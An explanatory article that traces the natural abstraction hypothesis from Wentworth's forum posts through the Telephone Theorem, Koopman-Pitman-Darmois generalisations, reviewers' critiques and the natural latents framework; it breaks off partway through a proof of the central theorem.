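# The natural abstraction hypothesis: from forum conjecture to natural latents proofs

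## What the hypothesis claims and where it came from

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world can be summarized well in few dimensions, using far fewer numbers than a full description would need, and that many kinds of mind, human and artificial, settle on roughly the same summaries. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), developed it in posts on the forum LessWrong and its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. The hypothesis resembles an older position in philosophy, that some categories, called "natural kinds", follow real divisions in nature. Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan drew this comparison in *Natural Abstractions* (2023) and noted that Wentworth's version also covers man-made things. In his version, "car" is probably as natural as "tree", whereas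 philosophers dispute whether artifacts can be natural kinds.

Wentworth's stock example is a gear spinning in a gearbox. Averaging the motion of the atoms around the gear's centre in any small patch of the metal, even one with only a hundred or so atoms, gives an estimate of how fast the whole gear turns. He calls the estimate reasonably precise, though in a real gear one would also have to average over time, since atoms in warm metal jiggle at hundreds of metres per second. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth treated it as the mark of a good concept that, like the gear's speed, it can be learned from many places and applied in many places. Nobody can reconstruct the velocity of one particular atom from a patch on the other side of the gear, and nobody outside the gearbox has a use for it.

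Wentworth observed in an earlier post, *Anatomy of a Gear*, that a gear of n atoms has 3n velocity components. Yet a single number, the gear's speed, is enough for predicting anything far away. Any predictor with limited memory, whether a mechanic or a neural network, therefore does better to track the speed and ignore the individual atoms. Lang, Jenner and Chan give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and heading, but tracking individual hairs wouldn't help, because noise swamps their effects before they could make any predictable difference to the mouse.

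### How the idea took shape

Most of the early work dates from 2020, but it began slightly earlier. LessWrong's *Abstraction* index includes an August 2019 post by Wentworth on abstraction and "embedded agency", the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. A sequence titled *Abstraction 2020* followed, also aimed at embedded agency and supported by a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

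The sequence opens with Wentworth's *What is Abstraction?* (2019). There he described abstraction as choosing a set of "queries" about a system, keeping exactly the information that bears on them, and discarding the rest. A street map of New York, for example, can answer queries about distances and routes but not about potholes. He immediately saw that if the queries can be whatever the map happens to answer, then anything is an abstraction of anything. His solution, under the heading "Natural Abstractions", was still only an intuition: some large families of queries all need roughly the same information, and which families these are depends on the territory. For a gas, a few macroscopic facts about its starting condition are enough to predict any later macroscopic measurement.

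In March 2020 Wentworth replaced the queries with distance. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* proposes that an abstraction keeps whatever information is relevant to things far away. Someone who types 4+3 into a computer can think about numbers and ignore voltages, because anything more than a few microns from the arithmetic circuit depends only on the numbers the voltages encode. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat the other stars as points with a mass. That June, *Public Static* (2020), a more polished write-up, explained the mechanism and stated the condition more cleanly. Noisy things in between wipe out the fine detail, so far-apart parts of a system are independent of one another once their summaries are known. Someone still has to decide what the parts are and which of them count as near, and Wentworth let that choice vary with the application.

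The project introduction came on 6 April 2021. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* Wentworth split the hypothesis into three sub-claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much lower-dimensional than the system can represent all the information relevant far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
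- Convergence: minds and learning systems of many different designs arrive at roughly these summaries and reason with them.

He called abstractability and human-compatibility empirical claims. He called convergence a more mathematical claim, which somebody should ideally prove, with experiments helping to work out exactly what to prove. He admitted that he did not yet know what the theorems should say. He regarded the hypothesis as a whole as mainly empirical, and most of the post is a plan for testing it.

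The division makes some sense. Whether noise and chaos destroy most detail depends on the universe we live in, but one could in principle derive which concepts a given learner will form in a given environment.

Wentworth gave physical arguments for abstractability. When balls bounce around a closed box without friction, their total energy, their number and the volume of the box stay constant. Chaos amplifies even tiny uncertainty about the balls' positions until those constants are all that anyone can still know about the starting state. He also pointed to the record of science. Billions of things could conceivably affect the speed of a sled on a slope, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets the same speed every time.

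His evidence about minds was thinner. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview with Daniel Filan, he pointed out that a baby who sees one or two apples and hears the word more or less has the concept. On his rough count, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort digital images into apples and non-apples, so a learner that considered all of them would need about 2^1,000,000 examples. He concluded that babies must start with a very short list of candidates. That seems right, but the list could come from the brain design babies share rather than the world they share. Lang, Jenner and Chan regard similarities between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general.

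Wentworth conceded in the same interview that good performance doesn't guarantee convergence. A system could encrypt its inputs, compute on data that looks like pure noise, decrypt its outputs, and still behave optimally. He expected convergence to come from the way evolution and machine learning search for solutions, because both tend to favour ones that keep working after small changes in the system's parameters or in the data. He had no theorem showing this, and his mathematics at the time mostly did not deal with agents.

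### Why alignment researchers cared

People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about quantum fields. Human values therefore have to be specified to a machine in terms of everyday concepts, which is far easier if the machine already has them. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth noted that a molecule-by-molecule simulation of some humans would contain their values, since it could predict everything they do, but that picking those values out would be very hard. In some neural networks, however, the concept "tree" corresponds to the activation of one neuron, one channel, or a direction across a few neurons, even though the networks were trained only to predict. If human values appeared in a similarly accessible form, much of alignment would reduce to pointing at the right concept inside the model. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that they would in a broad class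 of predictive systems. If they did, he gave a 10–20% chance that further training would make the system use its model of human values rather than the flawed feedback that people supply. The product is around 10%, which is also his overall estimate for alignment arriving "by default" in the short term, so he never presented the hypothesis as likely to solve alignment on its own.

The hypothesis could be useful even if human values are not natural abstractions. Lang, Jenner and Chan argue that AI systems would at least have simple internal representations of many human concepts, so researchers who look inside them would have a better chance of understanding what they find. If the hypothesis is false, it might be worth trying to make AI systems use human concepts.

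### The 2023 breakdown

By 2023 the work was spread in small pieces across many posts, and most of the mathematics was informal, so readers could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem. Lang, Jenner and Chan reviewed the posts, checked their understanding with Wentworth, and separated two claims that people sometimes conflate. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, which can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. Someone can accept the universality hypothesis and still think redundancy is the wrong account of which abstractions these systems share.

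They then numbered the subclaims, with the background assumption as claim 0.

| Label | Subclaim |
|---|---|
| 0 | Our universe abstracts well: good summaries exist that are vastly smaller than reality |
| 1a | Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same, relatively small, body of abstractions |
| 1b | The space of abstractions they use is roughly discrete |
| 1c | Most general cognitive systems can learn the same abstractions |
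| 1d | Humans and machine-learning models both use natural abstractions |
| 2a | Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information |
| 2b | Resampling or minimal latents give a formal definition of redundant information |
| 2c | Most information in our universe is not redundant |
| 2d | Locality, noise and chaos are the main reasons why it is not |

Human-compatibility from the 2021 post is now the human half of 1d. Convergence has been split into several parts, and the gear example shows why that was necessary.

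Claim 1a concerns which information cognitive systems keep. One system may track the gear's speed, another its mass, and another its temperature, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom. The phrase "most cognitive systems" is deliberately vague. Wentworth's working guess in 2023 was that the relevant class is distributed systems that arise from local selection pressures, which would include both brains and neural networks.

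Suppose two agents watch a gear that turns 10 times a second at a temperature of 300 kelvin. The first agent tracks speed and temperature. The second tracks two mixtures, speed plus a hundredth of the temperature (13) and speed minus a hundredth of the temperature (7). Both agents have the same information, because half the sum of the mixtures is the speed and fifty times their difference is the temperature. Claim 1a therefore holds perfectly, but neither of the second agent's concepts matches either of the first's. Varying the proportions gives any number of further agents, each with concepts only slightly different from the last agent's.

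Claim 1b, discreteness, is that real cognitive systems use speed and temperature but never, or hardly ever, the continuum of mixtures in between. This is a much bolder claim than similarity of information, and redundancy does not support it, since every mixture can be recovered from any patch of the gear just as well as the speed can. Lang, Jenner and Chan therefore state 2a in one direction only, saying that all natural abstractions are functions of redundant information but not all functions of redundant information are natural abstractions. They also found that none of Wentworth's results up to then bore on discreteness. The mathematics defined all of a system's redundant information together, without describing how it divides into separate concepts. Yet the hope for alignment depends heavily on discreteness, because pointing at a concept works only if there aren't many slightly different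 concepts close to it. Nobody expects the gaps between concepts to be perfectly clean, and the 2023 breakdown allows for some blurring where agents have different values or environments. Charlie Steiner, another writer on alignment, had already speculated that there might be too many near-identical natural abstractions for them to be of much use.

The hope could also fail if two minds both used natural abstractions but had few in common. Under Claim 1c, a general-purpose mind can learn any natural abstraction when it needs to, as a person who has never seen snow can learn the concept from a few examples. A larger mind may still track things in more detail than a human brain can handle.

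Among the redundancy claims, 2a is informative only because of 2c. If nearly everything in the universe could be recovered from many places, it would be unsurprising that concepts could be too. Wentworth felt less sure of the formal definitions in 2b than of most of the other claims.

### The probability theory it rests on

The mathematics uses a few ideas from probability and information theory, and a coin game introduces most of them. A bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Somebody draws a coin without showing it, tosses it repeatedly and calls out the results.

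The results X1, X2 and so on are observables. Which coin it is, is a latent variable: the listeners never see it, but it appears in their model because it explains what they hear. (With the gear, the patches are the observables and the speed is the latent.)

Before any toss, the probability of heads is 50%. After one head, the probability that the next toss is also a head rises to 82%, since the coin is now probably the one that favours heads. The tosses are not independent. Once the listeners know which coin it is, however, the first toss no longer helps them predict the next, because the chance of heads is 90% (or 10%) whatever came before. The tosses are conditionally independent given the coin. In the later theory of natural latents, this condition is called mediation. It is paired with a second condition, redundancy, which is that each observable alone is enough to recover the latent.

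Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X whose values have probabilities p, it is H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time about 0.47 bits, and a fair die log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Conditional entropy H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. Learning whether a fair die shows an even or odd number leaves three equally likely possibilities, so H(die | parity) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. H(parity | die) is zero because the number on the die determines whether it is even.

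Mutual information is how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A: I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B). It is 1 bit for the die and its parity, and about 0.32 bits for two tosses of the hidden coin. Given which coin was tossed, the two tosses have zero mutual information, meaning they are conditionally independent.

However, mutual information does not measure how hard it is to compute one variable from another. Lang, Jenner and Chan give the example of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The mutual information between a message and the function's output is as high as it can be, even though nobody can feasibly recover the message from the output. Two minds could therefore have as much mutual information as possible and still be unable to translate each other's concepts.

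Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula is D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), where P is usually the true distribution and Q is a model of it. If a gambler models the 90% coin as fair, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits per toss. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is also not symmetric, so if the coin is fair and the gambler believes in 90% heads, the divergence is about 0.74 bits.

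In this subject, KL divergence is mainly used to score conditions that hold only approximately. For example, the divergence between the actual distribution of two tosses of the hidden coin and the distribution they would have if they were independent, with the same individual odds, is 0.32 bits. This equals the tosses' mutual information, because the mutual information of two variables is the divergence of their joint distribution from independence.

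In a Markov chain, each variable depends on the past only through the one just before it. For example, one person tosses a fair coin and writes the result on a slip of paper, a second person copies the slip, a third copies the copy, and so on. Anyone who holds the fifth slip learns nothing more about the sixth by looking at the coin. Wentworth used a similar example, a coin and a written record that is wrong 10% of the time. If each step in the chain has that error rate, the first slip carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin, the second 0.32, and the tenth less than 0.01. If nobody makes a mistake, every slip carries the full bit, however long the chain.

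## The first theorems, 2021 to 2023: what held and what did not

Wentworth published an early theorem about abstraction in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021). It is named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. The wording usually arrives as nonsense, although its rough length often gets through. Wentworth suggested that all information behaves this way, and that over enough steps each part of it either survives almost perfectly or disappears. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), he wrote that the Telephone Theorem had been the main foundation of his mathematics of abstraction for about a year and a half.

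### The Telephone Theorem

Most physical systems don't look like chains, but one can divide them into layers that form a chain. In Wentworth's example, someone estimates a toaster's temperature from the air a short distance away. Each shell of air around the toaster is a Markov blanket, a boundary that all influence between the inside and the outside must cross. Given the exact state of one shell, knowing the toaster's state doesn't further help predict the next shell out. The nested shells therefore form a Markov chain, with the toaster as the original message. The layers can also be moments in time, such as successive snapshots of the gas in a sealed box.

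For any Markov chain M0 → M1 → M2 → …, the theorem is that there are functions f1, f2 and so on with two properties:

- For predicting M0, fn(Mn) is as good as the whole of Mn: P(M0 | Mn) = P(M0 | fn(Mn)).
- As n grows, fn(Mn) converges in probability to a limit, which means that the chance of any noticeable gap between the two shrinks to zero.

One choice of fn always works. It is the full probability distribution that an ideal reasoner who had seen Mn would assign to M0.

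The proof follows the mutual information I(M0;Mn). Passing a message on cannot add information about its source, so this number falls or stays level at every step. It also cannot go below zero. If it is finite to begin with, it must converge, and beyond some point in the chain the total loss still to come is tiny. For any two layers n and m beyond that point, with n the earlier, the loss between them is

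I(M0;Mn) − I(M0;Mm) = the average of D( P(M0|Mn) ‖ P(M0|Mm) ).

The right-hand side is the average KL divergence between the distributions of M0 conditional on each of the two layers. When the loss is tiny, the divergence is too, so the two distributions are almost always nearly equal.

In a numerical example, the slips have a second feature, ink colour. The first person tosses two coins, writes down the result of one, and uses the other to choose between red and blue ink. M0 is the pair of results, which contains 2 bits of information. Everyone in the chain copies the colour correctly but miswrites the written result 10% of the time.

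| Slip | Bits about the ink coin | Bits about the written coin | Total | Chance that the written result is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.531 | 1.531 | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.320 | 1.320 | 82% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.079 | 1.079 | 66% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.008 | 1.008 | 55% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 | 51% |

The total drops by 0.211 bits between the first slip and the second, which is exactly the average divergence between what the two slips imply. By slip 20 it has almost stopped dropping. Here fn(Mn) consists of certainty about the ink coin and a degree of belief about the written coin, and it converges as that degree of belief approaches even odds.

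The ink colour survives because each slip's colour equals the next slip's colour. Wentworth concluded more generally that information lasts only if a "deterministic constraint" carries it, meaning that some function of one layer equals some function of the next with probability 1. He added a large loophole: the equality only has to hold in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on, with a typical error of 1 mm per cut. No string exactly matches the one it was copied from, but each generation has twice as many strings as the last, so the new errors increasingly cancel out in the average. After one generation the average length is typically 0.7 mm off the original, after three it is 0.94 mm off, and the typical error never exceeds 1 mm. The average therefore keeps useful information about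 the original length forever, even though no exact constraint ever holds between generations.

Wentworth hoped that the theorem would make abstractions easier to compute. In an example that Lang, Jenner and Chan quote, he considered how small patches of wood in one part of a chair depend on patches in another. Writing out this dependence in full would take a table that grows exponentially with the number of patches. Searching for constraints instead requires only solving equations, which is difficult but far more manageable.

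Some readers thought the theorem had little content. One commenter's self-described "uncharitable summary" of *The Telephone Theorem* was that the distribution P(M0|Mn) is enough to predict M0, which is a tautology, and that a chain cannot keep losing information forever. This seems a fair description of the mathematics. The commenter suspected that Wentworth really wanted to replace those distributions with quantities like the pressure of a gas or the volume of a box, but the commenter had no idea how to find such quantities in general. The theorem also concerns only one fixed target, M0. Someone who wants to predict many different distant things might have to keep a different summary for each, and perhaps could not discard any information.

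Another reader objected that people often recover lost information, for instance by asking the speaker to repeat a sentence. The theorem still holds, because a layer has to include everything that could carry the information across. If the speaker still remembers the sentence, that memory belongs in the layer. This requirement makes real layers larger and harder to identify than those in the game.

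### The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

A sufficient statistic is a summary of some data that keeps all the information the data contain about an unknown quantity. Someone estimating the mean and variance of a normal distribution can keep just two numbers, the sample mean and variance, and discard the samples themselves, whether there are 1,000 or a million.

Few distributions are this convenient. The Cauchy distribution is also a symmetrical hump, but with much heavier tails, and no summary shorter than the full list of samples keeps everything they reveal about where its centre is. Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, worked out which distributions do allow short summaries, as Edwin Pitman and Georges Darmois did independently at about the same time. If the samples are independent and come from the same distribution, a summary of fixed size exists only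 if that distribution belongs to the exponential family:

P(x|θ) = h(x) · exp( f(θ) · g(x) ) / Z(θ).

Here θ is the unknown quantity, f and g are short lists of numbers, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The data and the unknown interact only through the product of f and g. For the normal distribution, g(x) is the pair (x, x²), so the summary of many samples is their sum and the sum of their squares.

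In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021), Wentworth dropped both assumptions about the samples. The variables can follow different distributions and influence one another, provided each interacts directly with only a few others. If D numbers summarize everything the variables reveal about θ, nearly all the variables must still follow the exponential form. There are at most D exceptions when the variables are independent, and fewer than k²D when each has at most k neighbours in the network. For example, k is 6 in a network wired like a circuit of NAND gates, with two inputs and two outputs per gate. If such a network had a million variables and a ten-number summary, fewer than 360 variables could be exceptions.

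The proof takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the data under θ and their probability under a fixed reference value of θ. For independent variables, this logarithm is a sum with one term per variable. If D numbers determine the whole sum for every θ, all but at most D of the terms must be combinations of the same D functions of θ, with weights that depend on the data. This is the exponential form. When the variables influence one another, each term also involves a few neighbouring variables, so the exceptions come in small clusters.

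The statement needed repairs. A commenter on *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* pointed out that the range of possible values must not depend on θ. If samples are drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown maximum, the largest sample alone is a sufficient statistic, yet the distribution is not in the exponential family. Another commenter asked what "dimension" could mean, since one number can encode two. For example, the digits of 0.123 and 0.456 interleave to make 0.142536. Wentworth's proof uses derivatives, so it assumes smooth functions, which rules out such encodings.

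All of this is about estimating a parameter. To connect it with abstraction, Wentworth put the abstraction in the place of θ. He conjectured in *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022) that, given the high-level variables XH, the low-level state XL usually has the distribution

P(XL|XH) = (1/Z) · P(XL) · exp( λ(XH) · Σ fi ),

where each feature fi depends only on one low-level variable and those that directly influence it. A gas at a fixed temperature T fits this form. The probability of each arrangement of its molecules is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and the energy E is a sum of local contributions. Such distributions have maximum entropy, which means they assume as little as possible beyond the average values of the features. If abstractions generally took this form, a program could store a list of features and multipliers in place of an impossibly large table.

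One of Wentworth's two partial arguments for the conjecture starts from the Telephone Theorem. The probability distribution over the source given one layer is an average of the distributions given possible values of the previous layer, and averaging tends to raise entropy. Everything except the conserved quantities should therefore drift towards maximum entropy. Wentworth called this argument hand-wavy, though he had checked the result by computer on small systems. The argument also could not show that the features are sums of local terms, because information in a telephone chain travels along only one dimension.

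His other argument applied the generalised theorem to a system's redundant information. It required the redundant information to be low-dimensional and the remaining details to interact only with their neighbours once that information is fixed. In a gear of known speed, for example, the rattling of each chunk of metal would depend directly only on the adjacent chunks.

In his 2022 research update, Wentworth was hopeful about a full proof, but by March 2023 he had told Lang, Jenner and Chan that the proof was wrong. The mistake was in the claim about neighbours. He also put an 80% chance on the whole statement being false. The generalised theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture, but Lang, Jenner and Chan reported that the theorem's relevance to abstraction had become unclear.

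In a March 2023 review of Wentworth's technical work, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, pointed out another gap. The generalised theorem assumes that a small summary of the data exists. Wentworth had been relying on the abstraction being small, but a small abstraction doesn't guarantee a small summary. The centre of a Cauchy distribution is a single number, yet no short summary of the samples captures everything they reveal about it. Soares thought that assuming a small summary was close to assuming the conclusion, since what needs explaining is why the world so often allows small summaries. In a chat log published with the review, Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and said that he had kept forgetting the distinction.

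### Redundant information and minimal latents

The summaries in the Telephone Theorem depend on how one divides the system into layers. In February 2022 Wentworth proposed a definition of redundant information that needs no layers. It starts with a set of values, X⁰, drawn from a known joint distribution over variables X1 to Xn. A resampling process then repeatedly picks one variable at random and replaces its value with a new draw from its distribution given the current values of all the others. If X∞ is the set of values after endless resampling, the amount of redundant information is the mutual information I(X⁰;X∞). The distribution P(X∞|X⁰), as a function of X⁰, contains that information and is usually written F.

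He illustrated the idea with human genomes. If someone discards one genome from a large collection and uses the others to generate a replacement, the replacement will match the original at the many positions where everybody is the same. At a position where 10% of people have a mutation, the replacement gets the mutation about 10% of the time. After enough rounds, what all humans share is still there, but the differences between the original individuals are gone.

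The procedure is essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard way of drawing samples from a complicated distribution. Statisticians normally want the samples to quickly become independent of the starting point, but Wentworth was interested in whatever information about the starting point persists.

With one coin and a perfect written record of how it landed, the procedure loses no information, because it redraws the coin to match the record and then the record to match the coin. If the record has a 10% error rate, each redraw has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and after 100 rounds almost no information about the original flip remains.

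Many noisy copies can preserve information for longer than one, but not forever. Suppose N people measure a stick, each with a typical error of σ. Wentworth alternately resampled the stick's length and the whole set of measurements, and found that the length drifts by about σ√(2T/N) over T rounds. With 10,000 measurements and errors of 1 mm, the drift is 0.14 mm after 100 rounds but 14 mm after a million. With any finite number of measurements, all information about the original length is eventually lost, but if the number of measurements goes to infinity first, the length is preserved forever. The definition's result therefore depends on the order of the limits. Wentworth knew this and set the problem aside, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later".

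He made two main claims about redundant information. The first was the claim about neighbours, whose proof later turned out to be faulty. The second was that distant parts of a system are independent given the redundant information, whatever layers one draws, so a single summary would replace all the separate telephone summaries. His sketch of the argument for the second claim relied on the first.

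Lang, Jenner and Chan sketched a different argument for the closely related claim that F determines every telephone summary. In the limit, every distant layer gives the same value for the summary. Resampling one variable changes at most one layer, so the other layers still determine that value, and the summary must be part of what resampling conserves. The argument is plausible, but they had not formalised it and wrote that they "can't be quite sure that this claim can be proven".

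The definition also leaves open how much redundancy to require. If every variable in a system has exactly one duplicate, resampling one variable at a time conserves all the information in the system, however trivial. A more sensible definition would resample several variables at once, but nobody had a principled way to choose how many.

Wentworth's next definition, from December 2022, starts with an agent that uses latents to explain what it observes. An agent that has seen many trees could use a latent for what trees have in common. Given that latent, each tree should reveal nothing more about the others. This condition, mediation, is too easy to satisfy by itself, since a latent that lists every fact about every tree would pass. Wentworth therefore looked for the smallest latent that passes. A minimal latent Λ* has two properties:

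- The observables X1 to Xn are independent given Λ*.
- Any other latent Λ that makes them independent contains all the information about them that Λ* contains. In other words, Λ* → Λ → X is a Markov chain.

All the observables except one can be treated as a latent. Given their values, only the omitted observable is still uncertain, so it has nothing left to depend on and mediation holds trivially. By minimality, this latent contains all the information that Λ* has about the observables, whichever one is omitted. Resampling any single observable therefore loses none of that information, so Λ* can contain only redundant information.

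However, a minimal latent often doesn't exist. For example, there is none for any finite number of tosses of the hidden coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. Every sequence of heads and tails is possible, and changing one toss at a time can turn any sequence into any other. A minimal latent would have to be unaffected by each change, so it could carry no information about the tosses. But the tosses are independent only given some information about the coin, so no latent meets both conditions. With infinitely many tosses, a minimal latent does exist, because the long-run frequency of heads reveals which way the coin is biased, and leaving out one toss doesn't change that frequency.

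Wentworth's remedy was a weaker condition for infinite systems, requiring only that any finite group of observables be approximately independent of all but finitely many others. He argued that redundant information satisfies this condition when each variable has a limited number of direct neighbours. He expected the same to hold much more generally, but said he had no proof or even a sketch of one.

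By this stage he had three descriptions of natural abstractions, in terms of distance, redundancy and minimality, and he counted their agreement among his main mathematical evidence for being on the right track. Their agreement is some evidence, but the argument for it was incomplete and applied to infinite systems. He had already noted in *Maxent and Abstractions* that the distance and redundancy versions might no longer agree under realistic approximations.

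### What the 2023 proofs covered

In March 2023, Lang, Jenner and Chan became the first to fully formalise the Telephone Theorem and the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which had been public for about 18 months. Chan proved the Telephone Theorem. Lang proved the other, apart from some regularity conditions that still needed clarifying, and the new statement also covers undirected networks. Wentworth's original sketches were fairly detailed, and his strategy worked for both theorems. The arguments about resampling and minimal latents remained sketches.

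The reviewers thought Wentworth should have been more precise from the start, because precise statements make mistakes easier to find. Wentworth replied in the comments that formality only helps when it is the right kind. He knew the theory would have to handle finite approximations but did not yet know how, so he had sketched proofs at the level of detail he expected to survive. The reviewers had some sympathy with this but still thought more precision would have got him to true results faster. The faulty claim about neighbours supports their view, since he had spent part of 2022 making plans that relied on it.

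### "Basically proven"

The sharpest disagreement was about abstractability, the claim that a summary much lower-dimensional than a physical system can represent everything about the system that is relevant far away. Wentworth wrote in February 2022 that this was now "basically proven" if his proofs roughly held up, but acknowledged in the same passage that he had not yet addressed the summary's dimension. Lang, Jenner and Chan objected that a proof that leaves out dimension cannot have basically proven a claim about low dimension.

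They were right. If the people in the chain of slips copy out an entire encyclopaedia without a mistake, the Telephone Theorem still applies, but the summary that survives is the whole encyclopaedia. The theorem does not rule out a physical world like that. One of the February 2022 proofs also turned out to be faulty, so Wentworth's own proviso was not fully met either.

Lang, Jenner and Chan believed that our universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances. They thought the support for this belief came from intuition and examples, and that readers could easily give the theorems too much credit. No theorem implied that different minds learn similar abstractions. A later reviewer of their post added that the theory would need to engage with learning theory, which studies what can be learned from a given amount of data and computation.

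Wentworth conceded the point about dimension, saying he had been "a bit overexcited at the time" and had made too strong a claim. He had treated deterministic constraints as practically implying low dimension because of intuitions from physics. In hindsight, he said, this was arguably not true in general.

### Infinite limits and finite things

Lang, Jenner and Chan also objected that the theorems mostly concern infinite limits, while useful abstractions exist at finite distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but not in another galaxy, where noise has washed it out, or at the heat death of the universe. Taken literally, the infinite limit therefore excludes the standard example of a natural abstraction. A theory of finite distances would have to address different questions, such as whether there are separate levels of abstraction or a smooth transition between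 them.

Some finite results are easy to get, but they are weak. A chain that starts with 2 bits of information can lose more than 0.01 bits at no more than 200 steps, so in a very long chain most steps lose almost nothing. Wentworth told Lang, Jenner and Chan about an unpublished result that applies similar reasoning without a chain. Suppose 2,000 variables carry information about a target with 10 bits of entropy, and we remove them one by one, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about the target. The losses cannot add up to more than 10 bits, so at some stage removing any one of the remaining variables loses at most 0.005 bits. Whatever information remains at that stage is almost perfectly redundant. Wentworth hypothesized that interesting abstractions are found at such plateaus. But the argument does not guarantee that any information remains by then, or show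 that a plateau corresponds to a concept anyone would use.

Soares had run into the infinite limit independently and shared Wentworth's overall hope. In the long run, even a superintelligence would have to rely on a gas's energy to predict one of its molecules, unless it could simulate the whole gas almost perfectly. Soares hoped that everyday concepts such as "window" might be similarly hard to do without. He spent many hours questioning Wentworth about the mathematics, including most of a 36-hour journey they shared.

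Soares focused on the claim that distant variables are independent given the redundant information. His first counterexample repeated a single variable, and Wentworth explained that the variables all had to be different, which meant that the theorem needed infinitely many of them. Soares then constructed an infinite case in which the mutual information was not the limit of its values in the finite approximations. The theorem therefore gave him no information about large finite collections, such as windows.

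Wentworth had said he was working to a physicist's standard of rigour. Soares replied that physicists use equations that work well in finite cases and let mathematicians worry about infinity, whereas Wentworth's theorem worked only at infinity. He called the flaw fatal for his own purposes, because he already understood concepts like energy in perfectly behaved systems and wanted to know what happens in messier ones. He also thought someone could probably repair the theorem, and he wanted to see it done.

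Soares described his reaction as a mixture of hope, disappointment and exasperation. He liked Wentworth's intuitions and was, on balance, enthusiastic about the research direction, but it exasperated him that Wentworth's plain-English claims went well beyond the theorems meant to support them. He considered a more charitable reading, that Wentworth meant only that he had some beliefs and some loosely related, suggestive mathematics. When Wentworth saw this in a draft, he answered "Nope!" and supplied a quotation to show that he had meant more, though he conceded several of the technical points.

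Soares also doubted the larger hypothesis. He guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would allow a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would heavily influence which ones it used. Neither he nor Wentworth had a theorem that addressed this. An experiment might have provided evidence, but nobody had yet run a major one.

Wentworth accepted the objection about infinite limits in his reply to Lang, Jenner and Chan. He wrote that he had been working on finite cases for a couple of months, and that they had proved harder than he expected when he wrote most of the original posts. He was less worried by their complaint that his definitions depend on the choice of variables, because he thought the local structure of physics settles that choice. At the end of 2023 he and Lorell published *Natural Latents: The Math*, whose framework handles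 approximation, which they described as a major missing piece.

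## Natural latents: the conditions and the translation theorem

Two agents can predict the same data equally well with different concepts, as the two gear-watchers did with their speeds, temperatures and mixtures. This problem, made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, suggests that even perfect agreement about predictions reveals nothing about the concepts behind them. Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions under which one agent's latent must still be a function of the other's. They published a first version in the December 2023 post *Natural Latents: The Math* and a cleaner one in the September 2025 paper *Natural Latents*.

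In the paper, Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models assign the same joint probabilities to two observables, X1 and X2, such as two chunks of gas or two batches of coin flips. Alice's model also has a latent ΛA, and Bob's has a latent ΛB. Alice doesn't know what ΛB is, but she wants a guarantee that anyone who knew its value could work out the value of ΛA.

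### The two conditions

A latent Λ satisfies mediation if the observables are independent once its value is known:

P(X1, X2, Λ) = P(Λ) · P(X1|Λ) · P(X2|Λ).

The KL divergence of the left side from the right measures how far a latent is from satisfying this condition. With two observables, it equals I(X1;X2|Λ), the information that X1 and X2 still share when Λ is known. If the divergence is at most ε bits, Λ is a mediator to within ε bits.

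Exact redundancy means that each observable alone determines the latent, so Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. Approximate redundancy means that H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) are both at most ε. In a photograph of a bicycle, for example, any small patch of the frame reveals the frame's colour. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

The LessWrong post *A visual guide to natural latents* illustrates the definition with a field of tulips and sunflowers. The tulips are red and under a metre tall, and the sunflowers are yellow and mostly over a metre and a half. Height and colour are strongly correlated across the whole field but not within either species, so species mediates between them. Height or colour alone is also enough to tell a plant's species. Species is therefore a natural latent over height and colour.

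Other latents satisfy only one of the conditions. "Species plus exact height" mediates but is not redundant, because a plant's colour does not determine its exact height. A constant latent is trivially redundant, since there is nothing to recover, but it explains none of the correlation. Mediation requires a latent to contain all the information the observables share, and redundancy rules out any other information.

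### A mediator determines anything redundant

Suppose that Λ is a mediator and that Λ′ is a possibly different latent that satisfies redundancy over the same observables. The central theorem is that Λ determines Λ′. The exact case takes four steps:

1. Fix any value of Λ. By mediation, X1 and X2 are now independent.
2. Functions of independent variables are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too.
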